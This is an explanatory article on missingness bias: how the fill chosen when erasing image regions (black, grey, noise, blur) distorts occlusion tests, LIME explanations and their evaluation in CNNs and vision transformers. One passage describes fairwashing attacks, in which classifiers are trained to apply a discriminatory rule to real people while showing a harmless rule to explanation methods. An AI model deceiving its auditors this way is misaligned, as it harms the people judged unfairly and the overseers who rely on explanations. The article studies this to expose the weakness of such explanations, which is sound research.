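# Missingness bias and the choice of fill when erasing image regions to test what a vision model relies on

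## Why erasing part of an image needs a replacement

To find out what a vision model relies on, an experimenter can cover or repaint part of an image, run the model again, and attribute any change in the output to the loss of what that region showed. But every pixel must have a value, so something has to replace the erased content, and the model responds to the replacement too. Researchers call the absence of a feature from an input *missingness*, and the replacement content the *fill* or *baseline*. *Missingness bias* is a systematic shift in the output caused by the fill or the shape of the erased area, rather than by the loss of the original content.

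In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), the researchers trained a classifier on 1.3 million photographs, then slid a grey square over test pictures and recorded what happened at each position. One picture showed a Pomeranian and a ball. A visualisation linked the feature detector that responded most strongly to this picture, in a late layer of the network, to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the detector's activity fell, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the detector responds to the face and that the classifier depends on the dog, not just on its surroundings.

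They may well be right, but the square did more than remove the dog's face. It also removed whatever else lay underneath and added a flat grey patch with four straight edges, which few if any training photographs contain.

### Units, and two ways of processing an image

A *unit* is one neuron, channel or learned feature direction in a network, and its *activation* is the number it produces for a given image. What counts as a unit depends on the kind of network.

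A *convolutional network* (CNN) slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values in its window by learned weights and adds up the products. The network then sets negative sums to zero. The first layer of the network that Zeiler and Fergus trained had 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. One filter's results at all positions form a new grid, called a channel or feature map, and the next layer slides its filters over these maps. A unit deep in the network therefore depends on a large area of the picture. To summarise a map as one number, Zeiler and Fergus added up its activity over all positions.

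*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *vision transformer* (ViT), which starts by cutting the image into square patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P yields HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches yields 196. Self-attention layers then update every token with information from all the others. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the network can handle sequences of any length that fits in memory, so researchers could later leave out the tokens of an erased region.

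When researchers call a unit a dog detector, they often mean that its activation overlaps with the dogs in images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored each unit of a CNN on how well its activation, treated as a segmentation, matched regions that people had labelled with a broad set of visual concepts. A high score for "dog" means that the unit is active where dogs are, but it doesn't show which feature drives the activation, such as fur, a pair of dark eyes, or the outline of a head against grass. Erasure goes further by changing the image and checking for an effect.

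Erasing a region can also affect a single unit and the final answer differently. In another picture that Zeiler and Fergus tested, the strongest late feature map responded to the text on a car, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. So a fall in one unit's activation is evidence of what that unit responds to, but the network's answer may depend on something else.

### A word can go, a pixel cannot

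*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is easy to remove words from a sentence but not objects from an image. Deleting "surprisingly" from "The film was surprisingly dull" leaves a shorter sentence, which a language model that takes sentences of varying length can still process.

An experimenter can delete a word from a text without putting anything in its place, which isn't possible with a region of an image, but the contrast is a little less clean in practice. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words from a text classifier's input, and only one was outright deletion. The others put a special mask symbol or a vector of zeros where the word had been, averaged the prediction over possible substitutes, or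 switched off the model's attention to that position. Depending on the word, deletion can also leave something that is no longer much of a sentence. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, even list omitting words from tokenized text among the removals that are often infeasible. That seems too strong as a claim about the mechanics, since Hase and colleagues did it.

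A CNN cannot leave out the erased pixels. Each filter computes a sum with one term for every pixel in its window, so the sum is undefined if any pixel has no value. As Jain and colleagues put it, one cannot leave a "hole" in the image. Nor can one close the gap, as one would after deleting a word from a sentence, because pulling the surrounding pixels together over a dog-shaped hole would distort everything around it.

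A model treats zero as an ordinary value, so filling an erased region with zeros does not mark it as missing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that uses a patient's blood sugar and has learned that very low levels are dangerous. Setting blood sugar to zero is meant to express "not measured", but the model treats it as a dangerously low reading. Black pixels cause the same problem in images, because they can also be part of a black object.

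Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that most models are functions of a complete set of features, so anyone who wants to remove some of them has to adopt a convention for what the model should compute without them. They also say that the result must not depend on the values of the removed features. Filling a region with plain grey meets this requirement because the grey is the same whatever was there before, but blurring doesn't, because the blurred patch is still computed from the pixels it replaced.

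Erasing part of an image to test what a model relies on has been linked to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing two situations that are alike in every respect except one. Erasure fits that method poorly because it changes at least two things, removing the old content and adding the fill.

### Notation, and the parts of a drop

Write x for the original image and M for the *mask*, a map with the value 1 at every erased pixel and 0 at every pixel that stays. The *fill operator* F produces the replacement content. The filled image is then

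x' = (1 − M)·x + M·F(x)

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where M is 0 the original pixel survives, and where M is 1 the fill takes over. For a plain grey fill, F(x) is the same grey whatever the image. For a blur, F(x) is a blurred copy of x, and for a generative fill it is new content that a second model paints to suit the surroundings.

Write a(x) for the activation of the unit under test. The *activation drop* is

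a(x) − a(x')

and a class probability can stand in for a with no other change; Covert and colleagues point out that removal works the same way whether one watches a prediction, a hidden layer or any other node in the computation.

Informally, the drop has three parts:

a(x) − a(x') ≈ loss of the concept + loss of other content in the region + response to the fill and its edges

The experimenter wants to measure only the first part, which for the Pomeranian is the effect of removing the dog's face. The second part is the effect of removing anything else under the square, such as a collar or a strip of background. The third is the effect of the grey patch itself, which can be positive or negative because a fill may excite a unit or suppress it.

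Suppose a unit's activation falls from 8 to 2 when a flat grey patch covers a dog and some of the grass around it. Losing the dog could account for all 6 points, or for only 1, with 2 due to losing the grass and 3 to the grey suppressing the unit. A drop close to zero is also ambiguous, because the edges of the patch could excite the unit by as much as losing the dog reduces its activation. A single measurement can't separate the effects of the dog, the grass and the fill. In a real network, these effects may not simply add up, because the same grey edge may have a different effect depending on what else is in the picture.

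A brain scan example from Sridhar and colleagues comes close to showing the third part by itself. Their classifier correctly predicted "tumor" on the full scan. They then blacked out patches away from the tumour, and the prediction changed to "healthy". The tumour was still in view, so the change can't come from losing the concept. Some of it could in principle come from lost context, but the blacked-out tissue was supposed to be irrelevant to the diagnosis.

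Zeiler and Fergus had some protection against this because they moved their square over every part of the picture. The label stayed "pomeranian" at most positions, so a grey square was not enough by itself to change it. The comparison is weaker for the unit. If its feature map is already at zero away from the face, it cannot fall further there, so covering a corner of the picture gives little evidence of how far grey would suppress the map where it is active.

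They also made a more direct comparison. In five photographs of dogs facing the camera, they masked the same part of the face and took the difference between the network's features before and after, which is an activation drop for a whole layer at once. Then they measured how much the signs of those differences disagreed between photographs. In the fifth layer, the disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. The presence of a mask cannot explain the gap, because every version contained one. The mask's position might explain it, if the random patches landed in different places across photographs while the eyes were always in roughly the same place.

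Hase and colleagues object to a common way of describing the problem, which they trace to Sara Hooker and colleagues. In that description, one cannot tell whether a model's performance fell because information was lost or because the altered input was *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the data the model trained on. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model the cause is clear, since someone replaced the features and the output changed. They add that a model trained on data like the altered input would be a different model.

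Their own objection is that training never determined how the model should respond to such inputs, so the response depends on accidents such as the random initial weights. They imagine a classifier that learned the sentiment of single words and never saw the mask symbol in training. Every explanation that masks a word compares the model's output for that word with its output for the mask symbol, which the training data did nothing to determine. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, but this one partly reflects the model's random initial weights.

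This seems right, and it limits what the three-part split can mean. Each part stands for a comparison with another image, such as the same scene photographed without the dog, rather than a quantity stored in the network. The experimenter usually doesn't have that other image.

### Attribution maps and LIME

Many experiments on fills start from an *attribution map* instead of testing a single unit. The map gives each pixel or region a score for how much it mattered to an output. A large positive score means the region raised the output, a large negative score means the region lowered it, and a score near zero means the region made little difference. The heat map made by sliding a grey square across a picture is one example. Other methods use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when each pixel changes slightly.

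LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides an image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), then repeatedly greys out a random selection of them and records the classifier's output. It then fits a linear model to predict the output based on which superpixels were left visible, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its score in LIME's map.

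*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) still describes LIME in much the same steps. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) used LIME's default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images, so each explanation was based on a thousand partly grey pictures. Taking more samples does not average out the effect of the grey, because a superpixel that contrasts strongly with grey does so every time LIME switches it off, and the effect becomes part of that superpixel's coefficient.

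### From grey squares to missingness bias

Researchers began changing the fill long before they had a common name for the problem. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues had replaced the single-coloured square with random pixel values by 2014. LIME used grey again in 2016. Agarwal and Nguyen objected that LIME's greyed-out samples were unrealistic, and made a variant that changed only the fill, using a generative model to paint the gaps. Covert and colleagues counted 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, including occlusion and LIME, and found that the operation was variously described as deleting information, ignoring features or using neutral values.

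In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues made "missingness" central to the discussion, though they acknowledged that others had compared notions of it before. They were studying integrated gradients, an attribution method that needs a reference image to represent the absence of all features. The method draws on cooperative game theory, where absence is well defined because a player is either in a coalition or out of it. Pixels have no such state. The usual reference image is black, so black pixels always score zero, even when they make up the object. Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternatives but could not say which was best.

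In 2022, Jain and colleagues adopted the word "missingness" and named the error "missingness bias", after finding that blacked-out patches pushed a CNN's predictions towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle". By 2026, Sridhar and colleagues were using the term for text and tables of medical data as well as for scans. They sort existing remedies by whether they change the fill, the model's training or its architecture, and propose a correction that adjusts only the model's outputs.

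## Missingness bias: how the replacement itself changes the output

### How a flat patch becomes evidence

A convolutional network processes a black square like any other part of the image. Many filters in its early layers respond to edges, meaning sharp changes in brightness, and a flat patch usually has an edge on every side. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tested the effect in ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers. They hid a central square of a dog photograph and replaced it with zeros at every layer. After the first block of layers, high activations ran along the top edge of the square. They call this an artefact and suggest that the abrupt change from photograph to zeros triggers the edge-sensitive filters. When they greyed out the square only in the input, as most experimenters do, the hidden area held non-zero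 values a few layers later.

Later layers combine edges into larger patterns, and the training dataset affects which classes the network associates with those patterns. Researchers train and test many of these classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, including "maze" and "crossword puzzle". For a network trained on ImageNet, dark squares on a regular grid are good evidence of a crossword, so an experimenter who blacks out scattered patches accidentally adds evidence for that class.

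The fill colour can also mislead a network. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the bird in pictures of prairie grouse, the network often answered "black grouse". When they blacked out bee-eaters, which are colourful, it tended to answer "kite" or "vulture". For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell less than it should have, partly because sunglasses are often black and obelisks often grey, and partly because the outline of the erased area reveals the class. The error can therefore go in either direction, leading an experimenter to overstate how much the classifier depends on seeing the grouse and understate how much it depends on seeing the sunglasses.

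### Why training leaves the response unsettled

The crossword and black grouse errors make sense in hindsight, but such errors are harder to predict, because a model's response to a partly erased image depends partly on accidents of training. Hase and colleagues name the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme weights). These also affect predictions on ordinary inputs, but for those the model at least has data to learn from. They call explanations shaped by such influences "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

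Experiments on text by Hase and colleagues show that two models can perform similarly on real inputs but very differently on erased ones. They trained one set of classifiers normally and another on both complete texts and copies with most of the words removed. The second set was only 0.7 points less accurate on average across six datasets. They then searched at random for the words whose removal would lower a model's confidence the most. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points for the normal models and 31.6 for the others. Some of that gap may reflect useful learning, since the second set had practice at answering from fragments. But using the fall in confidence to measure how much the words mattered would give very different results for models of nearly equal accuracy.

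Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a more extreme version of this for gradient-based attribution maps. They assume that realistic inputs lie on a *data manifold*, a surface within the space of all possible inputs. An image with D pixel values is a point in a D-dimensional space, but realistic images vary in only d independent ways, with d much smaller than D. They proved that for any classifier g with bounded gradients and any target explanation map, there is another classifier that agrees with g everywhere on the manifold and whose gradient map matches the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D.

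The proof needs differential geometry, but the reasoning is fairly simple. The gradient at a point has D components. Agreement with g on the surface fixes the d components that run along it and leaves the other D − d free, so one can set those to match the desired map exactly. With suitable scaling, each of the d fixed components adds at most 1 to the squared error, so the average over all D components is at most d/D.

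Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third input, tax, which always equals 0.4 × income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and an explanation based on these weights suggests that the bank relies mostly on income and tax.

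Erasure would fail here too, although Anders and colleagues didn't test it. For an applicant with an income of 1, setting the tax to zero makes the score jump by 400, even though the original rule didn't use tax. Switching the applicant's gender moves the score by only 1.8. The large jump occurs because zeroing the tax creates an applicant who earns money but pays no tax, and the bank's data contain nobody like that.

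They also trained image classifiers to keep their outputs while producing attribution maps shaped like the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent, and the maps' structural similarity to the target reached about 0.8, where 1 means identical.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a real image, but a grey patch is a large change. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) extends the attack to LIME and SHAP, which make large changes and score features from the model's outputs on the altered inputs. The attack works because altered inputs look different from real ones. In a follow-up, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell the two apart. The finished system applies a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to LIME's altered copies,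 so LIME reports the harmless one.

These attacks show that a model can be accurate on real photographs without responding sensibly to filled ones, though they aren't evidence that normal training produces such models.

The response is not necessarily random, though. Unlike the mask symbol in Hase and colleagues' thought experiment, a black patch has familiar parts, because dark pixels and straight edges are common in training photographs and only the combination is new. The network then applies features it learned to a picture they don't fit. If so, separately trained networks should often go wrong in similar ways, and Jain and colleagues found similar problems in several CNN designs, including ResNet-18, VGG-16 and InceptionV3.

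### Blacking out patches on ImageNet

Their main experiment used 10,000 images, every fifth one in ImageNet's validation set. They divided each image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out more and more of them, and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. For comparison, they used a vision transformer of similar size and dropped the erased patches' tokens instead of blacking out the pixels.

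Jain and colleagues removed patches in three orders: at random, most salient first and least salient first. They measured a patch's salience by its average value in an attribution map from a standard ResNet-50, and describe this measure as a rough guide to relevance. In one example, they blacked out some patches of a flatworm photograph. The ResNet classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The transformer classified it as "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

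The same thing happened across the dataset. On the original images, the ResNet's predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes. After Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of every image, the predictions piled up on a few classes, among them maze, crossword puzzle and carton. To follow this process they used *class entropy*,

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of images that the model assigns to class k. With 1,000 classes, H is about 6.9 if every class gets an equal share and 0 if one class gets every image. The ResNet's entropy fell severely as patches disappeared, in all three orders, while the transformer's stayed high.

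Entropy must reach zero with this fill because all 10,000 inputs are identical once every patch is black, so what matters is how early it falls. Balasubramanian and Feizi ran a similar test and measured the area under the entropy curve, which is larger when predictions stay varied for longer. With patches erased at random, the area was 2.57 for black, 3.29 for grey and 5.65 for their own method, which keeps the fill out of the network's computation.

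Predictions can be evenly spread across classes even if many are wrong, so Jain and colleagues also counted how often an image's predicted class changed. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. They also measured how far the new predictions were from the original ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that two dog breeds are much closer together than a dog and a crossword. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones. This is a serious problem for any method that erases one region to learn how the model uses the rest of the image, because the erasure itself largely stops the model from using it.

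Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel gave much the same results, while blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. Very large patches also reduced it. This fits the edge-based explanation, because separate squares 56 pixels wide have two-sevenths as much border as squares 16 pixels wide for the same erased area.

The size of the bias also depends on training. Jain and colleagues trained their networks with only random crops and horizontal flips, so no artificial patches appeared in the training images. Some common training recipes do include grey patches, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way lost far less accuracy under erasure. The concentration of predictions on "maze" was therefore found in plainly trained CNNs and may not affect every CNN as badly.

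### What this does to LIME

Jain and colleagues tested in two ways how missingness bias affects LIME's explanations, each time using 1,000 altered copies per image.

In the first experiment they changed only the fill colour. They made LIME explanations with eight colours, setting red, green and blue each to either zero or full strength, which gives 28 pairs of colours. For each pair, they took the k highest-scoring patches under each colour and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches on average, for a similarity of roughly 0.05. The ResNet's explanations agreed with each other almost as little as random ones did, so swapping a black fill for a white or red one could give a nearly unrelated explanation of the same prediction.

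These colours are extreme and don't include mid-grey, the most common choice. Two shades close to grey would presumably give more similar results, but that similarity wouldn't show that either result is right, so settling on grey only hides the problem.

The second experiment was a *top-k ablation test*, a common way to judge an explanation. The experimenter erases the k patches that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. If the explanation is good, the prediction should change after fewer patches are erased. Jain and colleagues compared four rankings on the ResNet: its own LIME explanation, one from a second ResNet with a different random seed, one from the vision transformer, and a random ranking. Erasing patches in any of these orders flipped the ResNet's predictions at roughly the same rate. On the transformer, with the erased patches' tokens dropped,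 its own explanation was best at flipping predictions and the random ranking had little effect.

The test of LIME's explanation also works by blacking out patches, so the ResNet result can't show that the explanation was worthless. If any 20 black patches are enough to change the ResNet's prediction from flatworm to crossword, even a perfect ranking will look no better than a random one. Jain and colleagues attribute the result to bias in the test itself, and they found that the test did separate the rankings on a ResNet they had retrained with missing patches.

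*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) compares masking ImageNet pixels in random order with masking them in the order given by GradCAM, a popular gradient-based attribution method. The model was VGG-16, another CNN, and its score fell faster with the random order. A faster drop is usually taken as a sign of a better explanation, but Wang and Wang reject the conclusion that random guessing explains the model better than GradCAM. The score probably fell faster because scattered random pixels create far more edges than the single connected area that GradCAM tends to highlight.

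However, black or grey fill does seem to make LIME's explanations themselves worse. Balasubramanian and Feizi applied LIME to a picture of a Bernese mountain dog and a cat. With either fill, parts of the cat received high positive scores for "Bernese mountain dog", and parts of the dog received negative ones. Over 512 images, they measured how well the scores for square patches matched the labelled outline of the object, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The result was 0.020 for black fill and 0.078 for grey. A poor match isn't always an error, because a classifier may legitimately use the background, but there is no obvious reason for parts of a cat to count as evidence for a dog.

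### Putting a number on the skew

In the brain-scan example from Sridhar and colleagues, blacking out irrelevant areas changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy". The example has only two labels, which makes the size of the bias easier to work out. Their classifier was a vision transformer, and they blacked out pixels instead of dropping tokens, so using a transformer does not automatically avoid the bias. The classifier still predicted "tumor" for a version of the scan that showed only some of the relevant areas. Across the dataset, however, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers left the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, unmasked.

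They measure such a shift with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between two sets of class frequencies:

D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of filled images that the model assigns to class k, and qₖ is the corresponding share of clean images. Each patch in a filled image has the same, independent probability of being erased. The divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies match, and it grows as they differ more.

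Sridhar and colleagues credit this measure to Jain and colleagues, who reported class frequencies and entropy instead. The two approaches are closely related. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over K classes, every qₖ is 1/K and the formula simplifies to ln K − H(p), which is how far the entropy falls below its maximum.

Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 clean scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy". After erasure it labels 20 "tumor" and 80 "healthy". The divergence is

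0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193

If the model classified every filled scan as "healthy", the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.693, the maximum when the clean predictions are split evenly. The order of the two distributions matters, since comparing clean with filled in the first case gives 0.223. The divergence is infinite if the model assigns any filled images to a class it never predicted for a clean one.

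Now suppose that erasure turns 15 of the 50 "tumor" predictions into "healthy" and 15 of the 50 "healthy" predictions into "tumor". The totals are still 50 and 50, so the divergence is zero, even though the fill has changed 30 of the 100 predictions. The fraction of changed predictions, which Jain and colleagues plotted alongside entropy, reveals errors that cancel out in the class frequencies.

The KL measure also uses only the top class and ignores the model's confidence in it. If the probability of "tumor" falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the label and the divergence stay the same, but LIME would measure a large effect. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) shows that poor calibration, where a model's reported probabilities don't match how often it is right, can bias explanations based on altered inputs. A model with a KL score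 of zero can therefore still give distorted attribution maps.

### How much of the change is a proper response to lost evidence?

A model should do worse when half of an image is missing, so some of the changes described so far may be reasonable. The KL measure doesn't separate these from bias. Suppose half of all scans show a tumour, every tumour fits inside one patch, and an experimenter erases each patch with a probability of one half. About half of the tumours disappear. A flawless reader would then see a tumour in 25 scans out of 100 and answer "healthy" for the other 75, where the chance of a hidden tumour is only one in three. That reader's KL score would be 0.131 without any bias. If a model scored 0.193 on the same task, more than half of that score could come from lost evidence.

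The objection is weaker for the ImageNet results. Erasing the flatworm might justify an answer such as "sea slug" or a guess based on the background, but not "crossword puzzle", since the original photograph contained no crossword.

Some of the best evidence comes from Balasubramanian and Feizi, who varied both the order of erasure and the shape of the pieces. They erased either square patches or irregular segments, which the Quickshift algorithm formed by grouping similar neighbouring pixels. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction erased, so a lower number means accuracy fell faster.

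| Pieces and fill | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches, black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Square patches, grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Quickshift segments, black | 0.395 | 0.124 | 0.767 |
| Quickshift segments, grey | 0.463 | 0.137 | 0.787 |

Erasing the most salient pieces first does the most damage for the irregular segments, but for square patches a random order does more, even though it spares more of the important content early on. Lost evidence alone can't explain this. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most salient patches tend to form one connected area, while random patches look like a maze. Accuracy also falls faster with a black fill than with a grey one, and lost evidence can't explain that difference because both fills remove exactly the same content.

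The table also partly supports the objection. Erasing the least salient pieces first does the least damage in every row, as expected if the network still uses the remaining content. The lost evidence and the fill both affect the output, and how much each contributes depends on the shape of the erased pieces.

Jain and colleagues rely more on their finding that predictions flip even when the least salient patches are removed first. This is suggestive, but it depends on their salience map correctly identifying irrelevant patches. They also found fewer flips in a ResNet retrained with missing patches, but by Hase and colleagues' argument, a retrained network is a different model, so its behavior can't show exactly what the original was doing.

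Sometimes the two explanations are very hard to separate. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the predicted lists of other objects stayed the same. Blacking out the people changed the ResNet's list more than dropping their tokens changed the transformer's. Missingness bias probably explains some of the difference, but a person crouching on a board is also good evidence that the board is a skateboard, so lower confidence in the skateboard after the person is removed may be reasonable.

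According to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), Bluecher and colleagues (2024) found that unnatural fills tend to lower a model's confidence in the original class while more plausible ones preserve it, and they use this kind of comparison to judge how reliable a fill is. But a fill can also preserve confidence by leaving some of the evidence in place, so the fill that changes the output least is not necessarily the best choice. Jain and colleagues found that blur reduced the bias on the ResNet, but they could still roughly make out the class of images that they had blurred completely.

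## Grey, black, noise and blur: what each fill removes and adds

Most erasure experiments use one of a few hand-made fills, which don't need a second model to generate the missing content. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video models, lists some typical choices. RISE, which averages a classifier's output over many randomly masked copies of an image, uses black. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, LIME uses the region's average colour, and Fong and Vedaldi blurred the region. The last column of the table below is inferred from how each fill works, not from experimental results.

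| Fill | How to compute it | What survives | What it adds | Concepts it tests poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Set every pixel to (0, 0, 0) | The outline | A flat dark patch | Black objects, shadows |
| Dataset mean | Use the average colour of the training images | The outline | A flat grey patch | Stone, fog, asphalt |
| Random colour | Draw one colour per image | The outline | A flat patch in a varying colour | Objects that happen to match the colour |
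| Noise | Draw every pixel separately | The outline | Fine speckle | Grainy textures such as sand |
| Region mean | Average the region's own pixels | The overall colour | A flat patch, often with faint edges | Colours, plain surfaces |
| Blur | Average each pixel with its surroundings | Colour, lighting, coarse shape | A soft area in a sharp picture | Colours, large smooth shapes |
| Shuffled pixels | Rearrange the pixels at random | The exact mix of colours | Speckle in those colours | Colours, plain surfaces |

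### Black, zero and mean grey

If an experimenter blacks out a killer whale, the white patches disappear but most of the body barely changes. A unit that responds to large dark shapes may stay active, and the small drop in activation would wrongly suggest that the unit doesn't respond to the whale.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measure how hiding a concept changes a model's output. Their seven fills include solid white, which contrasts strongly with dark hair or plumage but would do little to hide snow. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) point out that using any solid fill means assuming the model is neutral towards that colour, with no class biased towards it.

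RISE softens the edges of its black areas by enlarging a coarse grid into a smooth mask, M. Near the border, M takes values between 0 and 1, so the photograph fades into black. This leaves a band of pixels that are only partly erased.

Black became popular partly because of a rule of thumb, which Jain and colleagues describe, that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. A pixel with the value zero adds nothing to a filter's weighted sum. Jain and colleagues object that the choice is still arbitrary if the model adds constants to its sums, as most networks do, or if the experimenter masks only part of the image. A more basic problem is that most image classifiers do not represent black as zero.

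Before an image reaches the network, the usual code normalises it. For each colour channel c, it subtracts the channel's mean over the training set and divides by its standard deviation:

z_c = (x_c − mean_c) / std_c

The ImageNet means are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue on a scale from 0 to 1, or (124, 116, 104) on a scale from 0 to 255. Setting z to zero therefore paints the region grey. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses true black, which requires setting each channel to −mean_c / std_c, or roughly −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 with the usual ImageNet values.

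This is why the "zero image" that Agarwal and Nguyen used in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* is grey. Other models expect pixel values from −1 to 1, where zero is an exact mid-grey. So when researchers report only that they filled a region with zeros, the patch could be black or either of two greys.

Tokas and colleagues call the mean colour information-free under the normalisation that the model expects. This is true only in the sense that normalisation turns the mean colour into zeros, which add nothing to the first layer's sums. The network still responds to the edges of the patch.

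### Comparing with zero, and comparing with the average

A small linear model shows how much depends on the choice between zero and the mean. Suppose the output is

f(x) = 2x₁ + 1x₂

so the weights are w = (2, 1). For the input x = (0.9, 1.0), the output is 2.8. Across the dataset, the first feature averages 0.8 and the second 0.2. If an experimenter replaces feature i with a fill value bᵢ, the output drops by

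wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

| Fill | Drop for feature 1 | Drop for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 × (0.9 − 0) = 1.8 | 1 × (1.0 − 0) = 1.0 |
| Mean | 2 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2 | 1 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.8 |

The first feature appears more important with a zero fill, while the second appears more important with a mean fill. The model and the input are the same in both cases, and there are no edges or strange textures that could explain the difference.

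Both results are correct. The zero fill measures how much the output changes when a feature is set to zero, which counts the feature's whole contribution, while the mean fill measures the change when the feature is set to its average. The first feature adds a lot to the output for nearly every input, so it explains little about why this output is high. The second feature distinguishes this input because its value is far above average.

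The order of filling and normalisation can change which of the two questions an experimenter is testing, without anyone noticing. The drops are 1.8 and 1.0 if the code sets a feature to zero before subtracting the means, but 0.2 and 0.8 if it does so afterwards. The experimenter may describe either as a zero fill.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) also analyses linear models, and one of the fills it considers adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the feature instead of replacing it. The number averages 0.5, so in the example above the output would rise by an average of 1.0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. These averages depend only on the weights, not on the features' original values, so they measure how sensitive the model is to each feature but reveal nothing about this input.

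The example doesn't carry over completely to images, because a patch of average colour doesn't have average content. If half the photographs in a dataset show grass, the average photograph contains a fair amount of it, but a grey patch contains none. For a unit that responds to grass, a mean-colour fill is closer to the zero fill in the example than to the mean fill. Comparing with the average amount of grass would require pasting in patches from other photographs and averaging the results.

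### Random colours and noise

Choosing a random colour for each image prevents one colour from biasing every result in the same direction. Blacking out a prairie grouse can push a classifier towards "black grouse", but a random colour will do so only occasionally. The patch is still flat and still has edges, so averaging over many colours can't remove an error that all flat patches cause. That may be why Jain and colleagues found random colours about as harmful as black.

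Noise avoids the flatness of a grey or black fill. Tokas and colleagues argue that a perfectly uniform patch is unlike anything a camera records, because even a plain wall in a photograph has some texture and sensor noise. But most noise fills draw each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. This creates many tiny, sharp contrasts, which early filters may respond to more strongly than to a flat patch.

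The range of the noise matters too. Picard and colleagues draw one of their noise fills uniformly between 0 and 1, so the patch averages mid-grey if that spans the full brightness range. Tokas and colleagues use Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20, on a scale from 0 to 255, and clip it to the valid range. About half of the draws are negative and become 0, so the patch is nearly black with faint speckle. It should hide dark objects almost as badly as plain black does.

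Another of their fills blurs this noise with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. Averaging dark speckle over such a wide area should leave an almost uniform brightness of about 8 out of 255, though they say the patch is smooth and photographically plausible. If their description of the method is accurate, three of their seven fills are close to black.

### Fills that reuse the erased pixels

A fill can also be made from the region's own pixels, which helps it blend in but leaves some of the evidence in place.

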